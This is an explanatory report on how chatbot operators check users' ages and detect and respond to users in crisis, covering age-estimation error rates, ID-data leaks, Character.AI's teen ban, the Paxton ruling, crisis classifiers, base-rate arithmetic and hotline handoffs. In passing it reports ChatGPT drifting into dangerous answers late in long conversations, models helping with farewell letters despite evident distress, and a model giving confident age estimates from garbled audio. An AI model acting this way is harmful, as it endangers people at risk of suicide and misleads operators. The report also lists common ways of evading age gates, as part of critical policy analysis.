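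The system classifies accounts, and the thousand prompts came from only a handful of them, too few to yield an error rate. Adult testers also may not have logged in at the hours a schoolchild would. Still, if the system missed only 12% of accounts like these, it would miss two in a row about 1.4% of the time and three in a row about 0.2%. It seems more likely that the 12% doesn't hold for children who claim to be adults and have used ChatGPT for only a week. Fowler argues that OpenAI should recognise teenagers much faster or demand stronger proof of age before letting anyone in.

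### Guessing age from a conversation

ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the tester was 13, so the text contained evidence of the tester's age. Zhang and colleagues' detector, which looks for such evidence in Chinese conversations, did much better on its own test of 1,665 artificial conversations, half of them with minors. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 90% of the minors and that 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. The same language model without the detector's extra rules and checks found 88% of the minors, but only 83% of its flags were right, so the extra rules and checks mainly reduced false alarms about adults.

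An operator should expect fewer than 94% of flags to be right in practice, because most services have fewer children than adults. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 6% of the adults. On a service where one user in ten is a minor, it would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults in every thousand users, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Without the extra machinery, nearly two-thirds would be wrong. The adults in the test were deliberately hard to tell from teenagers, so the detector may wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary adults, but real teenagers may reveal less about themselves than the artificial ones did.

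The 90% also applies only when the detector starts an age check. In a separate test on 192 requests, it did so in only about 86% of the cases that called for one.

The fifty human readers judged the easy examples correctly 83% of the time but the borderline ones only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Guessing age from a voice

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general AI models that accept sound can recognise a child's voice. They played recordings of 278 American children under 13 to models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. For each recording, they asked three times whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

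Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers put a child over 13. Both extremes came from the same OpenAI model on the same classroom recordings, the lowest with thirty-second clips and the highest with six-second clips. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was steadier but not impressive. On scripted clips of children aged 5 to 10, its age estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, while always guessing seven would have been off by only 1.1.

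Many voice products turn speech into text before passing it to a language model, which makes age harder to judge. Given transcripts of the thirty-second clips, the Google and OpenAI models each attributed more than half of the answers to speakers over 13, although the children were about 8 to 11.

Even if an age check is rarely wrong on a single attempt, many children may get through if they keep retrying. When the researchers added background noise such as coffee-shop chatter, Gemini wrongly answered "over 13" only 6% of the time. But they asked it 27 times about each child, and 68% of the children passed at least once.

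Stewart and colleagues also found faults that an operator might never notice. A defect in the connecting software garbled the recordings sent to Gemini, but the model still returned confident estimates and raised no error. Those estimates averaged 37 years for children whose average age was 7. For one seven-year-old, the estimate was 48 with the faulty software and 7 after an update.

The 42.5% error rate excludes cases where the model refused to answer or a technical failure occurred. The rate falls to 14.7% if the operator treats all of those users as children, and rises to 80.1% if it treats them all as adults. An error rate for a voice check means little unless testers explain how they counted refusals and failures.

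Asking the model two questions partly solves the problem. If a product accepted a speaker only when the model both answered "yes" to whether the speaker was over 13 and estimated an age of at least 13, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings. In the worst case, 24% of the children still got through at least once in three attempts.

The recordings included no adults, so these results don't measure how often the models misjudge adults. A model that answered "no" every time would have scored perfectly. Stewart and colleagues also didn't test software built specifically to estimate age from speech, which may do better than general models.

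Even a good result can quickly become outdated. OpenAI retired the model in the study in May 2026, during data collection, and its replacement refused all 924 requests to judge whether a child was over 13. An operator that had tested its age check in April would have needed to retest it in June.

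## What do age gates cost, and how do people get round them?

Even an age check that never made a mistake would collect documents and face images that someone could steal, and it would turn away adults who cannot prove their age. It would also take chatbots, or parts of them, away from teenagers who find them useful.

### Leaked documents

In autumn 2025, an intruder broke into the systems of 5CA, which handled customer support for Discord, and demanded a ransom from Discord. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. 5CA had the photographs because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. The breach was still causing problems for Discord in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against the company's plans for wider age checks.

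Discord stressed that the intruder had breached its supplier and not Discord itself, but that makes little difference to someone whose passport was exposed. The case also shows a weakness in layered age checks, because adults who have to appeal with a document can't choose who stores it, which in Discord's case was a help desk.

A much larger leak came to light in September 2026. Krebs (2026), in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, reported that a criminal marketplace was offering scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. He found his own among them, along with those of nine friends and relatives who had let him look. The scans were traced to IDScan, a New Orleans firm that checks documents for other businesses. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reports that IDScan confirmed a breach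 in a notice dated 4 September but told search engines not to list the page. Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, reports that a later filing listed 13 million people. That would mean almost twelve scans per person, so the discrepancy still needs explaining.

These scans seem to come from places like car-rental desks and a cannabis shop, not from chatbots. But a firm that checks ages for chatbots could build up a similar collection, and many of the people whose scans it held wouldn't know the firm's name. The sellers said they had been copying new records for over a year. IDScan says it learned of the breach around the day Krebs published.

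Cryptographic proofs reduce this risk but don't remove it. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) points out that even a zero-knowledge proof depends on an earlier identity check. The EU's age-verification app, for example, shows a platform only that the user is old enough, but the user has to set it up with an official document or something similar. The objection is weaker if a bank issues the proof using a birth date it already has on file, because the check then creates no new store of documents. Deleting ID images soon after the check, as some laws require, also leaves less for thieves to steal.

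An operator might also misuse the data. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) warns that smaller companies, with far less money than OpenAI, may be tempted to exploit age data for advertising. Character.AI's privacy policy already said it might share users' data with advertising partners. The Center still wants age checks, but with outside auditors to test them.

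### Adults who can't or won't prove their age

Soon after OpenAI introduced age prediction, it put some paying adults in ChatGPT's teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one user who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie. An appeal corrects a mistake only for people willing to use it, and error rates don't measure that limitation. Complaints like these don't show how many adults OpenAI misjudged.

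Other adults have no suitable ID. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults lack a driving licence or similar photo ID. In the invented service described earlier, with 900,000 adults, requiring documents from everyone would shut out about 99,000 of them. If only the 9,000 adults who failed the easier checks had to show a document, about 1,000 would be shut out. The real number would probably be higher, because face checks most often mistake the youngest adults for children, and 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no such ID. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors face similar problems.

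Age checks can also make a service less anonymous for everyone. If people can use a chatbot without an account, its operator must either repeat the check at every visit or find a way to recognise people who return. Lueks and colleagues therefore expect age rules to push services towards accounts and tracking. Someone who wants to ask about an abortion or a gambling debt may not ask if they must first show a passport. Lueks and colleagues also fear that governments could reuse the same systems to check nationality or residence status.

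### What teenagers lose

One in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice, according to a Stanford finding cited in ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, argues that a ban would cut them off from support they can get at any hour, even when no trusted adult is available. It adds that some teenagers ask chatbots about their sexuality or health because they don't feel safe raising these subjects at home.

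*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes users' accounts of age restrictions. Some supported limits on sexual content but objected to also losing comfort and creative play. Users who relied on a chatbot to cope said the restrictions took that support away, and they wanted time to adjust and something to turn to instead.

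Distress at losing a chatbot, however, might mean either that the chatbot was helping or that the user had become dependent on it, which is one of the harms age gates are meant to prevent. The evidence of lasting benefit in JCOTS's review was also thin. But even someone who thinks a teenager is better off without a companion chatbot can accept that it shouldn't be taken away overnight.

### How people get round a gate

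The simplest way to get round an age gate is still to give a false birth date. A child can also use an adult's account, or have an adult complete the check for them. Lueks and colleagues think this works best where an operator checks age once and stores the result, as OpenAI does after a successful appeal.

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a device appear to be in another country, which helps only if the operator's rules differ between countries. A VPN might get someone round a chatbot's age check that applies only in Italy, but it wouldn't by itself defeat age prediction that OpenAI applies worldwide. Lueks and colleagues note that moving an Apple or Google account to another country is much harder than visiting a website through a VPN, so a check in the app store is harder to get round this way.

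Users can also switch to a service with no age gate, or download a model and run it on their own computer. A downloaded model has no operator watching the conversation, so the user may lose crisis detection along with the age check. Lueks and colleagues conclude that evasion limits how well any age check can work. Governments could make evasion harder by banning VPNs or restricting which software people may install, but Lueks and colleagues consider the damage to privacy and access to information too great.

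The number of people who leave is harder to establish. The UK began enforcing age checks for pornography in July 2025. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that British visits to sites that ignored the rules rose sharply over the following month. It also describes research on Louisiana and other American states, where some users turned to VPNs and others to sites that didn't comply. The paper gives no figures for either country, and a rise in visits wouldn't show how many of the visitors were children. VPNs also make it harder to count visitors by country, since a British user with a VPN may be counted as Dutch.

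Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media took effect on 10 December 2025. Its results would be a poor guide to chatbots even with good data on closed accounts, because a 15-year-old who loses Instagram might spend more time with a chatbot.

### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s is the closest thing to a real-world trial of excluding people from a chatbot. The company was responding at least partly to pressure from regulators and parents, and it had also faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

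Some young "power users" got several more weeks of access after the November cut-off, with an hour a day to chat with characters they already knew, Sherwood News reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

Character.AI first tried to identify teenagers by the kinds of character they chose to talk to. This behavioural inference relied on a single, unreliable clue, since many adults also like cartoon heroes. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that the company then introduced a layered check, which used Persona's tools alongside its own.

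Character.AI replaced open chats for teenagers with "Stories", in which they pick characters and a genre and then make choices as the plot unfolds. This structure leaves much less room for a conversation to drift towards sex or suicide, but it also gives a lonely teenager less room to talk about a bad day, which some of the old users wanted. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* says that the new format didn't convince safety advocates.

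Some teenagers probably stayed on Character.AI after the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that young people still get in. Its evidence is anecdotal. For example, many young people post their characters and chats on TikTok, but some of those posts may predate the ban.

Others went elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found small companion apps, many run by one person, that try to attract users whom the bigger platforms have turned away. Their age checks are weak, harmful characters are easy to find, and the developers can read private chats. A teenager who moved to one of these apps is almost certainly worse off. But the Bureau doesn't count how many teenagers moved, and the ban could still have done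 more good than harm if most of the others stopped using companion chatbots.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the ban was probably not the only cause. The company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but it said in its court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The company planned to find a buyer by early December and to close the platform if nobody would keep it running. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raises the question of what will happen to millions of private conversations. Character.AI says that its privacy policy still applies and that users can delete their accounts.

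### Whether to gate at all

Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media want companies to keep minors away from companion chatbots until they can show that the chatbots are safe. A toy maker can't sell a toy and wait for injuries to reveal whether it's dangerous, and these groups think the same rule should apply to chatbots. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had built specifically to be safer. In Congress, the GUARD Act would go further and ban minors from companion chatbots outright.

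Some children who are shut out of chatbots will move to something worse. Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that age limits on alcohol reduce drinking even though some teenagers get round them. But those teenagers usually drink the same beer as everyone else, while those who get round a chatbot ban may end up with a more dangerous product. The case for exclusion therefore depends heavily on how many children switch to more dangerous products.

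ITIF opposes both bans for minors and age checks for all users. It wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a phone. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and operators would not hold new data that could leak.

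But the flag is optional, so an operator relying on it would treat every unflagged child as an adult. In arguing against storing children's chat logs for parents to read, ITIF warns that some parents don't have their children's best interests in mind. Children with neglectful parents may need protection most and are the least likely to have the flag. An operator could identify some of them by also inferring age from behaviour, and ITIF praises OpenAI's age prediction as a voluntary measure.

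Another option is to make the standard version safe for children and let adults ask for fewer restrictions. Lueks and colleagues explain that a British code on children's data offers services a similar choice between treating every user as a child and finding a reliable way to tell children from adults. Discord has moved in this direction by giving teen settings to anyone it can't identify as an adult. With this default, failing to identify a child does much less harm. It would also protect vulnerable adults, whom an age gate doesn't protect.

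*Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) objects that adults whose age Discord's software can't determine still need a face scan or a document to lift the restrictions. The default therefore means that fewer people have to give up privacy, but some still do. Defaults strict enough for a 13-year-old could also deny adults frank answers about sex or drugs. For a general chatbot, safe defaults still look like the best of these options if they restrict things that few adults need, such as simulated romance, and don't restrict information.

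### What the Supreme Court decided about pornography sites

American lawmakers can't choose freely among these options, because the First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law on age checks. The law requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the pornography industry, had argued that the law burdened adults' right to see lawful material.

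The justices disagreed mainly about how demanding a test the law had to pass. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that no less restrictive measure would serve a compelling purpose. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority chose the easier test. It reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking for proof of age, so the burden on adults was incidental. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law regulates speech based on its content, and adults have a right to see that speech.

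More than 20 states have adopted similar requirements, according to CSMaP, but the reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a general chatbot, because most of what ChatGPT writes is nothing like pornography. Teenagers have a right to read about algebra or the Vietnam War, and in 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because violence wasn't a category of speech the state could withhold from them. A law that kept under-18s off general chatbots would restrict much speech they are entitled to receive, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. The law would also make adults prove their age before asking a chatbot anything.

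The one-third rule doesn't fit chatbots either. A pornography site has a library that someone can sort and count, but a chatbot writes each reply on request. CSMaP argues that this makes percentage thresholds meaningless.

*Paxton* also concerns what a government may require, so it doesn't stop a private company from setting its own age limit, as Character.AI did. A law that required proof of age only for erotic chat, such as the adult mode that OpenAI postponed, would be much closer to the Texas law and would probably have a better chance in court.

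## How does a chatbot recognise that a user is in crisis?

A crisis can begin halfway through a conversation about homework or rent, and the operator has to detect it from what the user writes. The model that writes the replies can do this, as can separate classifiers that check messages and whole conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, use both methods.

### The model's reply and the separate classifier

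According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should direct them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes two ways of shaping Claude's replies. The system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, includes guidance on sensitive subjects. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers during training.

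If the model is the only detector, its reply may be the only record of what it detected, and the operator has nothing to count or pass on. A model can also recognise distress and still respond badly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

Operators can use a classifier, separate from the chatbot, to detect signs of crisis and trigger a response. Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner shows the user how to reach a helpline or a trained professional, even if Claude's reply doesn't. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Some of them block replies that violate the model's safety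 training. In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports the company's claim that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

Both kinds of detection can fail. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It also said that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange, so ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first but give a dangerous answer many messages later. A classifier takes no part in the conversation, so it may still flag the user's messages after the model's replies have become unsafe.

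A flag also achieves little if nobody reviews it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Raine family's count of 377 flagged messages is consistent with this if software scored the messages automatically and nobody reviewed the results.

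### Why the history matters

Someone who asks a chatbot how to find a new home for a dog is probably moving or has developed an allergy. If they wrote an hour earlier that they wouldn't be around by spring, the question may mean they are preparing to die. A classifier that scores each message separately would give the question the same low score in both cases.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect cues that build up gradually. The cues may also be spread across separate conversations, and a model with access only to the current one can't connect them. OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a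 limited time. Mental health specialists advised the company on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

OpenAI reports that the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the clues were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal in conversations unrelated to suicide, which is a good reason to delete the notes quickly. Another reason is privacy, which Partnership on AI lists among the constraints on assessing how much danger a user is in.

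Even a full history can be ambiguous. A request for a farewell letter might come from a novelist or from someone who intends to leave it for their family. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most models in one evaluation were too willing to help with such writing even when the user's distress was apparent. Anthropic's classifier errs towards caution and also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide, so some novelists will see a crisis banner they don't need but can ignore.

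Unlike a spam filter, a chatbot can ask users what they mean. If the user answers honestly, a direct question about suicide may settle in one message what a classifier could only estimate. Anthropic's tests of longer conversations check, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions.

### Thoughts, plans and imminent danger

Suicidal thoughts, which clinicians call suicidal ideation, range from a passing wish to be dead to persistent thoughts of killing oneself. Someone with a plan has begun to decide how, when or where. Danger is imminent if the person intends to act very soon and has the means, or has already started.

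A protocol that gave all of these people the same response would fail many of them. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. Most of them need someone to take them seriously and tell them where to find support. Sending the police to all of them would be absurd and would teach people to keep such thoughts to themselves. Someone with a plan needs prompt contact with a clinician and, ideally, a person nearby who can put the means of suicide out of reach. If someone has already taken an overdose, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance.

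OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar progression. ChatGPT offers local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. When a user or a third party reports a concern to Anthropic, the company assesses the "specificity and imminency" of the suicide risk, meaning how detailed the person's intentions are and how soon they might act.

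A suicide plan may be a stronger warning sign than a wish to die. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 71 studies. The odds of later suicide were 8.5 times as high among people who had voiced a plan as among those who hadn't, and about three times as high among people with a wish to die as among those without one. But only four of the studies covered plans and two covered a wish to die, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

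### Crises other than suicide

OpenAI's early safeguards focused on acute self-harm and could miss other emergencies. The company gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. This may be mania, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence, but ChatGPT might have treated it as a joke and played along. A detector designed to identify sadness would also miss it. People with psychosis, who lose touch with reality, may not think they are ill, so they may ask the chatbot for help against imaginary persecutors without mentioning their health.

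Eating disorders are hard to detect because questions about calories and weight are so common. The warning sign is often a pattern over weeks, so conversation history matters even more than it does for detecting suicide risk. Detection also has to lead to a response. When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed disordered eating or suicidal thoughts on new ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent's, no alert arrived. It is unclear from this test whether the software missed the signs or failed to send the alert.

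To detect threats to others, the operator must distinguish real intentions from other writing about violence, such as news, history, fiction and expressions of anger. OpenAI uses classifiers and reasoning models to flag conversations, and trained staff then assess them in context. The company looks for an "imminent and credible" risk but doesn't require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a time, because someone planning an attack may never mention them to a chatbot.

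### How many users show signs of crisis

The 0.15% figure mentioned earlier comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It is the share of weekly active users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some users are in both groups. Of all messages, 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

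NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) uses the same data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. That is probably an undercount, because the 0.15% leaves out anyone who only hints. But the figure also depends on a detector that raises false alarms. OpenAI warns that with conditions this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot.

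Operators also can't use OpenAI's figure of a million to estimate how many people need immediate help. It combines planning with intent and doesn't separate people who might act within the hour from those who might act next year.

### Why most flags are wrong

Consider an invented service with 10 million users, 10,000 of whom are in acute danger in a given week. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

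- It correctly flags 9,000 people and misses 1,000.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 users, which is 99,900 people.
- It therefore raises 108,900 flags, of which about 8% are right.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the work takes 18,150 hours a week, or about 450 people working 40 hours each. Because crises happen at all hours, around 108 of them would have to be on duty at any moment, and more when traffic is heavy. ChatGPT has at least 80 times as many users, so at the same rates OpenAI would need about 36,000 reviewers.

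In OpenAI's terms, the hypothetical detector has a recall of 90% (it finds 90% of real cases) and a precision of 8% (8% of its flags are correct).

The service could raise the threshold. Suppose that the detector then catches only 60% of the people in danger but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. Alternatively, the service could keep the original threshold and have a slower, more capable model reread every flagged conversation in full before a person sees it. Suppose that this second model keeps 95% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the wrong ones:

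| Arrangement | People in danger missed | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% | 454 |
| Higher threshold | 4,000 | 9,990 | 38% | 67 |
| Original threshold and second model | 1,450 | 9,990 | 46% | 77 |

Rereading gives much better results here than raising the threshold, and requires only ten more reviewers. But the second model adds little unless it can distinguish cases that the first could not, for instance because it has the whole history.

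Operators seem to struggle with the review workload. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. OpenAI aims to have a trained person review each alert to a user's chosen contact in under an hour. This is feasible only if the software sends reviewers a small fraction of the conversations that mention suicide.

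### What nobody can predict

Even a reviewer who reads the whole conversation cannot reliably tell whether the person will attempt suicide. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues combined, about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. Some may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have developed them later. Outside psychiatric care, only about 0.3% of people who expressed such thoughts died by suicide during the studies, many of which followed people for years.

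*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms identified between 45% and 82% of cases, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and correctly ruled out 91% to 95% of other people. Spittal and colleagues found them no better than clinicians' existing questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who gets treatment.

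The difficulty again comes from the base rate. Spittal and colleagues considered a flag that identifies people with ten times the usual odds of suicide. In a general population where one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a flagged person's risk would be about one in 1,000, so 99.9% of flags would be wrong. Among people who have recently left hospital after self-harm, about 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, 83% of flags would still be wrong.

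These studies are an imperfect guide to chatbots because many of the algorithms used health records to forecast events months or years away, whereas a chatbot operator may have what the person wrote ten minutes ago. A message such as "I'm going to do it tonight" is far better evidence of immediate risk than a diagnosis from last year. A detector of such explicit statements could work well even though long-range prediction doesn't, but it would miss people who give no sign.

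Having different responses for suicidal thoughts, plans and imminent danger is largely consistent with the many clinical guidelines that discourage sorting patients into high and low risk, provided the operator treats these levels as descriptions of what someone needs now and not as forecasts of who will die. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing everyone's needs and offering everyone aftercare, whatever their score. The equivalent for a chatbot is to ask how someone is, offer a helpline at the slightest sign, and help any user who asks, however low their score. Calling the police should require evidence of present danger, such as a stated intention to act tonight or an attempt already under way, and not just a high risk score.

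## Who is told about a crisis, and does telling them help?

After software flags a conversation, the operator has to decide who else to tell, if anyone. The options below run from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Who learns of the crisis | Who makes contact | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline number | Nobody, unless the user calls | The user | A number that works where the user is |
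| Handoff to a counsellor | A counsellor | The operator, if the user agrees | A hotline with someone free |
| Chosen contact | A friend or relative | The operator | Enrolment by the user and the contact's consent |
| Parental alert | A parent | The operator | Linked accounts |
| Police referral | The police | The operator | A way to find the user |

Researchers have evaluated crisis lines many times, but they know much less about what happens after an operator alerts a parent or calls the police.

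### A hotline number

A crisis referral only helps if people use the number and the call does them good.

Crisis calls seem to help, at least for a while. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of services that suicidal adults can use without a referral, a long wait or high cost. Nine of the studies covered phone lines and seven covered text services. People were generally less distressed and less suicidal by the end of a conversation, including in Belgium, Taiwan and Lebanon. A Canadian study found that volunteers did as well as paid staff. The exception was a moderated Dutch forum where users supported one another. Only 35% of the users surveyed felt better afterwards, while 12% felt worse and 12% had visited the forum to find suicide methods.

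Most of these studies compare how callers feel at the start and end of a call. Someone in acute distress may calm down within an hour anyway, so a study without a comparison group can't show how much the counsellor helped. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, an earlier review, found that the evidence supporting crisis lines came largely from uncontrolled studies, and that many of those with a longer follow-up lost touch with a substantial share of callers. One study found a higher suicide rate among callers. The reviewers think this is because people who call crisis lines are already at higher risk, which seems right.

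Better evidence on deaths comes from the United States, where the 988 line opened in July 2022. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides* (2026) reports that a team led by Vishal Patel of Harvard used death records going back to 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the line. Between the launch and the end of 2024, 35,529 people in this age group died by suicide, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) adds that deaths were 18.2% below projections in the states where answered calls increased most, and 10.6% below in states with little increase.

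Suicides fell more where the line answered more calls, as one would expect if 988 saves lives. But the fall of more than 10% in the low-growth states suggests that something else was also reducing suicides, or that the projection was too high. The gap of about eight percentage points between the two groups of states is probably a better estimate of the line's effect than the headline 11%, although those states may differ in other ways too.

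Many people who see a hotline number don't use it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a way to change that on Koko, an app whose mostly young users help one another with stressful situations. Software picked out 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis and showed all of them a list of crisis services. Half then carried on as usual. The app asked the other half how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer saw a menu of common worries with a short response to each. For example, someone afraid that a call would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

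In a follow-up about eleven hours later, 48.9% of respondents in this second group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% in the first group. Fewer than half of users responded. If none of the others had used one, the shares would be about 21% and 16%. Either way, a few automated questions and answers raised use by roughly a quarter. The result relies on users' own reports, and Morris co-founded Koko.

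*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes a similar trial at the Dutch national helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the helpline's website. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting a counsellor. The trial enrolled people with severe scores and little desire to contact the helpline. Half received a general message and half one that addressed their own reason for hesitating, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help in the past. This time the tailored message didn't increase immediate contact. Of those who saw it, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. It did make people say they were more likely to get in touch later.

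Both groups still clicked far more often than the website's usual visitors. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and that simple choice may have mattered more than the wording before it. The comparison is rough, because the participants had volunteered for a study and more than a third dropped out. But even if every dropout is counted as a refusal, more than a fifth clicked "helpline". A chatbot could easily copy this by showing a button that opens a call or chat with a counsellor, instead of giving a phone number at the end of a paragraph.

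The main danger of giving out a hotline number is that it may create the false impression that the chatbot's operator has dealt with the problem. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Someone who has ignored the number twenty times probably has a reason, and the chatbot would do better to ask about it or offer something else.

### Passing the user to a counsellor

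In a warm handoff, the first helper stays with the person until the next one takes over. A nurse might walk a patient down the corridor and introduce them to a psychologist. A chatbot could ask whether the user wants to talk to a person, open a chat with a counsellor in the same window, and keep talking with the user until the counsellor replies. With the user's permission, it could also pass on a short summary so the user doesn't have to explain everything again.

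A counsellor in the same chat window might suit people who find calling a hotline too big a step. Of the reluctant Koko users, 53% said they "just want to chat" and about 14% had no phone. It is less suited to people who would rather keep talking to the AI, a problem Partnership on AI raised, because the counsellor is still a stranger.

Spahn and colleagues' review offers some hints about how to design a live handoff, which neither the Koko trial nor the Dutch one tested. On a Canadian suicide-prevention site, many visitors left when a questionnaire asked for personal information, so a handoff should ask for as little as possible. In one American study, only 44% of the callers whom a crisis line referred to mental health care went on to use it, so a counsellor's referral alone is often not enough. Further contact may help. In another study, 79% of callers said that follow-up calls had stopped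 them from killing themselves. Their answers can't prove that they would otherwise have died, but they are a good reason for a counsellor to call back.

Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, wants laws that require clear transitions to human support and make operators report how long handoffs take. Waiting time matters because a user who has agreed to talk to someone may no longer be willing after a long wait.

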